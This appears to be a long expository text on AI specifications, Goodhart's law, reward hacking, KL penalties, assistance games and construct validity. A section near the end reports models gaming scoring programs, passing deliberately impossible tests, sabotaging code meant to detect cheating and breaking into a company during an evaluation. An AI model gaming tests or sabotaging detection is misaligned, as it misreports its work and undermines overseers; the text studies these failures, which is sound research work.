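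Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposed a value to 6 for one that strongly favoured it. The researchers used the scale to score every model's answer on both values. They defined the disagreement on a request x as

D(x) = max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the models' scores on one value and s₂ the standard deviation on the other. If half the models score 6 on a value and the other half score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, which the researchers took as the threshold for high disagreement. Within a varied subset of 300,000 requests, they found substantial divergence across most of the models on more than 70,000.

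Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things, so their disagreement proves little about any one specification. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Model Spec. Three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the entire document and voted on whether each answer complied. The researchers were most interested in requests on which all five models failed, because if the models give very different answers and none complies, the document may not allow any acceptable answer.

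| Majority verdict of the judges | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five OpenAI models comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers grouped requests by how much the five OpenAI models disagreed. All five failed on 0.7 per cent of requests in the group with the least disagreement and 9.7 per cent in the group with the most. An answer counts as a failure here if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

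When the researchers read the flagged cases, they found contradictions. The Model Spec of the time told the model to assume that users had good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. If a request could serve either legitimate research or an attack, the model broke one of these rules whether it answered or refused. The researchers also found vagueness. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The researchers judged that both had broken the rule to take an objective point of view, though they doubted that a neutral position exists on such a question.

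The judges also had trouble with the wording. Each pair agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. Developers also use language models to grade answers during training, so the choice of judge would affect whether a model learned to write that curriculum. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly points out that where principles conflict or leave gaps, much is left to the discretion of human annotators and training algorithms.

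However, the models' shared failures don't prove that the document is faulty, because all five models come from one company and may share a fault that the document does not have. All of them refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach, since the Model Spec of the time ruled no topic off limits and included the tobacco example. The document's rules do conflict, which could explain the refusals. It is also possible that the document was clear and the training failed, or that the models behaved well and the rule is bad. Disagreement scores cannot show which of these interpretations is right. The result is also weakened by o3 being both a judge and one of the five models tested, and it depends heavily on how the votes are counted. If a single judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, all five models fail on 49.4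 per cent of the requests with the highest disagreement, instead of 9.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also treat some of the specification's latitude as a defect. When a user in danger wanted instructions for building weapons, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but all passed. The researchers conclude that the specification lacks the detail to separate better answers from worse ones. That may be so, but nobody could write a specification that dictated the best answer to every request, and an attempt would probably be wrong in places, as happened with the refrigerator contract that ruled out good refrigerators.

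The percentages describe the April 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised several times. According to Infobae, the latest revision gives clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. Developers can apply the method to each new version to find clauses that need work. It would probably not have drawn Meta's attention to the clause on romantic conversation, because that clause was fairly clear and judges applying it would have had little to disagree about.

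### Formal specifications and who checks them

Ordinary language is vague, so some researchers want to write specifications in mathematics instead. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the safety specification if the world model is right. In some versions the proof shows only that the probability of failure is below some limit. The proposal has the same structure as W, S ⊢ R, but its "safety specification" corresponds to the requirement R, not the specification S, because it concerns effects in the world.

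Song and colleagues include a more modest project under the same heading, in which researchers extract an algorithm that a model has learned and rewrite it as code that a computer can verify. They expect this to work for only part of what a model has learned. Similarly, a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the process by which she recognises her mother. Nobody can yet give strong guarantees of this kind about the behaviour of a leading language model.

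Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs guarantee things about symbols, not about the world, and that the threats people most want to exclude are too complicated to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond anything biologists have. Smith's 1985 objection was the same, though applied to a different target. Supporters can answer that a world model may be cautious instead of complete, allowing for many possibilities where the science is unsure, and that engineers already have good models for some tasks, such as running an electricity grid. This answer is fair for those tasks but much weaker for a chatbot, because a chatbot's effects depend on what millions of people do with its advice.

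The proof takes the safety specification as given, so the specification has to be checked separately. To turn "do no harm" into a formula, somebody has to decide which measurable states of the world count as harm, and somebody else has to check that decision. Supporters expect AI systems to help draft specifications for people to review, but the reviewers must be able to understand what they are approving. Any parent could read the passage on children in Meta's standards and see what was wrong with it, but very few could do that with a page of logic.

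The difficulty is more manageable for AI-written code, because the person who wants the program is often available to answer questions. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research and his colleagues work on turning an informal request into a formal specification that a computer can check the code against, which they call intent formalization. No algorithm can prove that the specification is faithful to the request, because the request is informal. But an engineer can test the specification on examples before anyone writes the program.

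Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and an AI system proposes this specification: each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, as does one that always returns 7, 7, 7, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. To expose the omission, the programmer tests the specification on an input with a known answer. The list 2, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 2, so a specification that rejects this output is too strong. She then alters the correct output to produce wrong ones, as in mutation testing, and a specification that accepts any of these is too weak. The table uses four wrong outputs: an empty list; 1, 2; 1, 1, 2; and the unsorted 2, 1, 2.

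| Specification | Accepts the correct output? | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Each item is at least as large as the one before | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| As above, and the output is as long as the input | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Each item is at least as large as the one before, and every value occurs as often in the output as in the input | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Each item is larger than the one before, and every value occurs as often in the output as in the input | No | 4 of 4 |

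A condition on length still accepts 1, 1, 2, but a condition on how often each value occurs rejects it. The specification in the bottom row rejects all the wrong outputs, but no program could satisfy it for this input, because it requires one 2 to be larger than the other. An engineer who tested only wrong outputs would rate it as highly as the correct specification.

Madeline Endres, Lahiri and colleagues applied such tests in 2024 to conditions that language models had written from programmers' descriptions of their code. Some of the conditions caught 64 real bugs in a collection of past faults from Java projects. However, the tests need correct outputs, which have to come from somebody who knows what the program is for. A related tool shows the programmer a sample input with its output and asks whether that is what she meant. This is validation on a small scale, and it works because she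 can recognise a correct output, such as a sorted list. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used the tool were more likely to judge AI-written code correctly.

All these methods find faults that are visible in the text or in what models and programs do with it. Contradictions, vague terms and loopholes are visible in this way, but a bad aim may not be. Suppose the numbers in the list are the ages of job applicants, and a recruiter wants them in order so that she can ignore everyone over fifty. The specification in the third row of the table is still exact and consistent, and the programmer will confirm that the sample output is what she meant, but nobody has consulted the applicants over fifty, who have reason to object.

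## What optimisation does to an imperfect objective

A reward model that predicts raters' choices well can become a poor guide to those choices once developers train a system extensively on its scores. Training favours answers with unusually high scores, and for those answers the scores can match raters' judgements much less closely.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. If a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, the highest scorers owe part of their scores to luck. Optimisation may also push a system into a range where the correlation no longer exists. Someone may raise the proxy in a way that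 doesn't affect the goal, as when a landlord holds a match under a thermometer instead of heating the room. And someone who knows the measure may deliberately exploit it.

To calculate the effect of luck, suppose each candidate answer has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is the scorer's error. V and X are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and value is 0.71, which might well satisfy a developer who tested the scorer.

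The developer now generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages about 3.5. V and X contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winning score, about 1.8, is true value and the other half is luck. Among the top 1 per cent of candidates by score, the correlation between score and value is only about 0.30.

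Harder selection still helps in this example, even though the score overstates the true value of the selected candidate. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an expected true value of 2.7. This benefit depends on the shape of the error. The right-hand columns of the table replace the normal error with one that follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. Half of these errors still lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 300 is greater than 100.

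| Candidates | Normal error: average winning score | Normal error: winner's expected true value | Heavy-tailed error: median winning score | Heavy-tailed error: winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 46 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4,600 | less than 0.001 |

When the error in a score is heavy-tailed, choosing the top scorer from ten candidates brings some benefit, but choosing from 10,000 brings almost none, because the winner is the candidate with the largest error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the error's distribution matters: with normal error, the correlation between score and true value fades very slowly as selection gets stricter, but with power-law error it can turn negative, and further optimisation then reduces the true value. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*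 (2025), optimisation remains useful when the true value has heavier tails than the error, because the top scorers are then mostly candidates with exceptional true value.

Choosing high scorers can do worse on average than choosing at random only if the error depends on the true value, for instance if the scorer overrates bad answers most. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that error and value are independent. They found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails, but they constructed a case with heavy-tailed error in which overoptimisation occurs.

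### Staying close to a system that works

Developers penalise the trained model for moving too far from the starting model, hoping to keep its answers to the kinds that the reward model scores accurately. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all outputs of P × log(P/Q), where P is the probability that the trained model gives an output and Q is the probability that the starting model gives it.

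*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the protection from a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's error has heavy tails. Some models then earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model, yet are no more useful than it. Suppose the starting model writes a piece of nonsense once in a trillion answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives that nonsense a score of one million. A trained model that writes it once in 100,000 answers raises its average reward by 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.0002, because nearly all its answers are the same as before.

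Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the true value, the true value of the best model for the penalised objective grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided the true value itself has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models to see whether light or heavy tails were closer to reality. The scores looked roughly normal in most of their samples, though one sample of random text was ambiguous. They also searched for nonsense that scored highly, but what they found was so improbable that using the best example in 1 per cent of answers would add about 13 units of divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03.

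This is reassuring about those two models, but they are small by today's standards. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also concede that the independence assumption seems to be violated in practice, as it would be if raters systematically overrated flattering answers. The theorem on heavy tails shows only that bad models with high rewards exist, not that training will find them. It doesn't apply to bounded scores, such as pass or fail on an automatic test, but bounded scores don't prevent cheating, since a program that tricks the test gets the same full marks as one that solves the problem.

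*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. A traffic engineer, for example, might use average speed in place of total commuting time because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under some base policy, meaning an existing way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. In an earlier experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, simulated self-driving cars kept the average speed high by blocking a slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited.

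Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on a different quantity, the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q. In the nonsense example, it is about 100, while the KL divergence was almost zero. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, their guarantee amounts to:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If the proxy gain is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.4. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound is negative, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control and on a language model, and it led to better true reward in all four.

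To use the guarantee, a developer has to know r, which requires measuring the true reward on at least some examples, and those measurements may contain errors. The guarantee is also strongest for systems that behave much like the base policy. It is therefore more useful to a company that wants to somewhat improve a chatbot whose effects it already understands than to one that wants a system to do things no person or machine has done before.

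### Objectives that leave something out

So far the proxy has measured everything that matters, but with errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that measures some things perfectly and leaves others out. In the paper's model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps increasing it.

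The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table adds illustrative numbers for a system that starts with a diverse feed and a contented community.

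| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A developer who validated the system midway would have seen the objective and the true value rise together. If she had then let it continue optimising, users would have ended up worse off than at the start.

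The main theorem's more drastic result is that, under certain conditions, the true value eventually falls below any given level if the robot optimises any fixed objective that omits something. One condition is, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value as it increases, or takes more and more resources to increase. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being stop at zero, so the loss is small. The theorem doesn't apply if the robot stops early or if its work doesn't affect the omitted attributes.

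Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that either of two changes helps. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was. A gain in the objective is then a gain in true value, provided the objective reflects how the person values the listed attributes. The second is for the person to keep replacing the objective with one that covers the attributes she currently cares about most. True value is then guaranteed to improve until the attributes that matter most are equally pressing, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often she steps in. A wasteful robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, and in the worst case the only safe course would be to switch it off at once.

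Both remedies are hard to apply. A robot can't hold constant something it can't detect, and a person who chooses new attributes at each step must notice which ones have become scarce. Developers can still follow the second remedy by treating an objective as a draft and validating it again whenever the system has changed the world enough to matter.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy is a complete rule for how the system acts in every situation, possibly with some randomness. If no such pair exists for a proxy and the true reward, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, however far the proxy is optimised.

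A robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy reward is unhackable, meaning that it never ranks one outcome above another that she values more. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although she would rather have the two rooms clean. To keep the proxy unhackable, she can leave out details only if they together matter no more than any single detail she included.

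Randomness makes the standard much harder to meet. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and proxy values of 10, 2 and 0. The proxy ranks all three correctly. Now add a policy that tosses a coin at the start and follows either A or C. Its average is 5 on both measures, so it ranks above B on the proxy but below B in true value. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, on the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from the useless case in which one of the two rates all policies the same. The result still holds if the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness.

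With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists if the policies don't all lie on a single line when each is plotted as a point by how often it takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem missed. The correction makes little practical difference, because the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and a developer still can't tell whether hers is one.

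A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them, so these results don't show that systems trained on proxies will behave badly. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward ignores climate change. They call their own definition "arguably too strict", and their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. They still make a useful recommendation, which is to treat a learned reward as a means of training a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and then to validate the policy itself before deployment.

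### Overoptimisation and reward hacking in practice

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how far a reward model could be trusted. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model picked the better answer from each pair, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

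The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. The researchers described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When they picked the best of many answers, the gain in the gold score was close to d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the results. This gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain was close to d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. A KL penalty mostly had the same effect as stopping early.

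If the errors in these reward models had been independent and normally distributed, the true value would never have fallen, so the actual errors were more harmful than that. But the gold model was itself a reward model with its own mistakes, so strictly the experiment shows how a small model diverges from a large one under optimisation, not how either diverges from people's preferences.

More recent evidence comes from systems whose objective is to complete a task, often one that a program scores. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought one reason for the difference was that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. When METR asked the model whether such conduct matched what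 the user intended, it answered no every time, so it could evidently recognise the intended goal even though it had pursued the score in those attempts.

Cheating is hard to count because somebody has to decide what qualifies. In 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this problem with a benchmark called ImpossibleBench. They altered the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes the tests violates those instructions. GPT-5 passed more than half of the impossible tasks in one set drawn from real software projects.

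A model that learns to cheat in one setting can also misbehave in others. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and in 12 per cent of attempts at a separate test it also tried to sabotage research code meant to detect such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. They had chosen the tasks for their weaknesses, so that rate doesn't describe a model that the public uses. The result is consistent with *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that lists misspecified rewards among the training incentives that can lead to deception.

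In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation was scored.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* compares specification problems to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, though he didn't want his food to change. A servant given the same order would have spared the food, because he would have treated the order as evidence of what the king wanted. Some researchers think AI systems should treat their objectives the same way.

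In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called one version of this idea inverse reward design. The system infers which true goals would have made the designer's objective a sensible choice, on the assumption that the objective led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind.

Suppose a gardener programs a delivery robot to minimise a penalty of 3 for each metre of lawn it crosses and 1 for each metre of anything else. She tests it in a park that has only lawn and gravel, and it behaves well. In a second park, the robot can cross 10 metres of flower bed or go round on 20 metres of gravel. The penalty is 10 for crossing and 20 for going round, so a robot that follows its objective literally will trample the flowers.

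A robot that uses inverse reward design interprets the gardener's objective in light of the test park she wrote it for. Her figure for lawn is informative, because a different figure could have led to a bad route there. Her figure for everything else gives no information about flowers, because the test park had none and the objective would have worked there however much she valued them. The robot therefore relies on its prior belief about flowers. Suppose that belief gives an 80 per cent chance that the true penalty is 1 per metre and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10. The expected penalty for crossing 10 metres of flowers is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, so the robot goes round.

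In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formulated in 2016, the robot can also learn from the person while it works. Both have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the robot can ask the gardener about the flowers, with a penalty of 3 for the delay. It will then cross if she doesn't mind and go round if she does, so its expected penalty is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 3 = 15, compared with 20 for going round without asking. The robot asks because it is uncertain about the goal and her answer could change what it does.

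But the robot also learns from what the gardener does, using a model of how her actions depend on her goals. Suppose it assumes that she would walk across the bed 70 per cent of the time if she didn't care about flowers, and 10 per cent of the time if she did. One morning she is late for a train and runs across. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its model doesn't account for her hurry. Its estimate of the probability that she values the flowers falls from 20 per cent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.56), or about 3 per cent. Crossing now has an expected loss of 13.1, compared with 13.3 for asking, so the robot tramples the flowers without asking.

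In Zave and Jackson's terms, the link between behaviour and goals is a world assumption that somebody has to validate. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't validate it, because the same actions fit both a person who pursues a goal competently and one who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything wrong. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't remove the ambiguity. Psychologists can supply better assumptions about haste, habit and error, and a robot could allow for the possibility that its model is wrong, but both require further assumptions about people.

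The robot also can't be uncertain about things it can't represent. If its sensors don't distinguish flowers from gravel, it will cross the flower bed with complete confidence. Still, it seems better for a system to ask when its instructions don't cover a situation than to assume it has permission. Developers can test whether it asks by using situations where they know the answer.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

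*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes a large collection of specific requirements instead of one objective that tries to capture the whole goal. Each requirement has a measure of loss, a set of situations in which to apply it, and a threshold for acceptable loss. The aim is to minimise the chance that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection. Once the system meets a requirement, reducing its loss on that requirement further does not advance this aim.

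The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose a rare hazard appears in one of every 100,000 situations, and the model gives equal probability to steering round it and hitting it. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the human driver did. Here the penalty is 0.69, but it adds only 0.000007 to the average. If the model also lowers its average loss by 0.01 by predicting slightly better how drivers drift from side to side on a wide road, it will look better than a safer model. If ordinary roads and hazards have separate requirements, better imitation on wide roads cannot make up for hitting things.

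Thresholds also reduce the effect described by Goodhart's law, because training does not reward pushing a measure past its threshold. Developers can also train on some requirements and hold others back for testing. A system that has learned only to satisfy the training requirements is likely to fail some of the held-back ones.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this takes. Losses run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator accepts the system only if it passes every requirement in a fresh random sample. If she wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a system that violates more than 5 per cent of the whole collection of requirements by more than 0.1, she can draw 120 requirements and test 35 examples of each, or 4,200 examples in all. If she will tolerate such violations in only 0.1 per cent of requirements, she needs nearly 6,000 requirements and about 210,000 examples. The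 calculation doesn't depend on how complicated the system is, but it assumes that the developer finished the system before the evaluator drew her sample. A company that adjusts its system after a failure therefore needs new requirements for the next test.

The paper also gives a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the system is failing. The method provably satisfies all the training requirements, provided that a single model could satisfy almost all the requirements with room to spare and that ordinary training does well enough under every weighting. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no experiments, and they leave open how many requirements a system must be trained on before it can be expected to satisfy new ones.

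Every guarantee is relative to the collection of requirements, which may contain thousands of near-duplicates and still omit an important part of the goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that faithfully represent people's intentions is an open problem. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but it might share blind spots with the system it is meant to test. People can also share blind spots, as the staff who approved Meta's chatbot standards did.

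## Measuring whether the intended effect occurred

A developer whose requirements are complete still has to check whether the system had the intended effect. For the mathematics tutor, the goal is for children to understand fractions. The developer cannot observe understanding directly, so she has to measure something else, such as test marks. But a test, like a specification, can fail to capture the intended effect. If it repeats the exercises that the tutor drilled, pupils may score well and still be unable to halve a recipe.

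Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quality, such as understanding, that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures that quality. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms people blame on unfair software result directly from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

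A measurement should at least be reliable, meaning that it stays the same when what it measures hasn't changed. Many US school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. But reliability isn't enough, since bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too heavy are reliable. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The right-hand column of the table applies each to a score for teachers.

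| Aspect | Question | For a teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Would the ranking astonish the teachers' colleagues? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do test marks reflect what a teacher does for a pupil's confidence? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Do head teachers and parents rate the same people highly? |
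| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | Does the score partly measure how well off the pupils are? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to calculate it? | Do the pupils of high scorers do better years later? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Do scores rise over a teacher's first few years? |
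| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements? | Do teachers drop whatever isn't in the test? |

The teacher scores do badly on several of these. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, and she lost her job. One widely used scoring system consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor, non-white or English-learning pupils. Jacobs and Wallach concede that better teachers may avoid those schools but think it far more likely that the scores reflect inequality. They also warn that agreement between two measures is worth little if both have the same flaw. For example, if two models predict crime from arrest records, their predictions will agree but miss the same crimes.

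Consequential validity blurs the distinction between validity and validation, because it depends on what kind of world people want to live in. James Popham, an American testing specialist, objected in 1997 that the consequences of a test matter a great deal but aren't part of its validity. Keeping consequences separate from validity seems clearer, since a thermometer is no less accurate if a school uses it to send healthy children home.

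### The cost of care as a measure of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who will benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such algorithm, which affects millions of patients.

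Nobody can observe in advance how much a patient will benefit. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most, and the algorithm's developer used a patient's medical costs in the following year to represent need. Both steps sound reasonable, since sick people cost more on average.

Unlike most outsiders, Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, and to data on the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

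At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia among Black patients at the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors. The algorithm predicted these lower costs correctly and so ranked Black patients as less needy than equally sick white patients.

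A common test for bias would have cleared it. Let R be the risk score and Y the outcome. The score is calibrated across the two groups if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

which means that Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. If Y is cost, this is roughly true. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. If Y is illness, it is false. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault for the same reason, because they compare predicted costs with actual costs. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, and its accuracy metric was also the prediction of cost.

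To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each algorithm put at highest risk.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
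| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared the three on accuracy alone could have defended any of them, yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Doctors could have corrected the original algorithm's choices, but they changed little. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent that random enrolment at each level of risk would have produced, and that difference could easily be chance.

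The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the method. With the new target, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

That single change greatly improved the scores, but better scores don't establish that patients' health improved. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it depends on diagnosis, so it will miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. The researchers also did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most. Someone with advanced disease may gain less from an extra nurse than someone who has just begun to deteriorate. To find out, a health system would have to offer places to a random selection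 of eligible patients and later compare their health with that of the rest.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure, the study's best known, needs some care because it comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until those at the threshold are equally ill. The algorithm they actually trained on chronic conditions reached 26.7 per cent, in a different part of the data.

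### What benchmark scores measure

Developers of general-purpose models seldom have an outcome as close to the need as a patient's chronic illnesses. They mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels that a benchmark should connect. For a medical chatbot, the background concept might be a loose idea such as "good at medicine". The systematised concept is an explicit definition, such as telling lay people correctly how urgently they need care. The measurement instrument is the set of questions and the marking scheme, and the measurements are the marks for individual answers.

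Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. If a team writes exam questions without first defining "good at medicine", critics can't easily tell whether they are disputing the questions or the definition. The health-cost case had the same problem, because "risk" covered both illness and expense.

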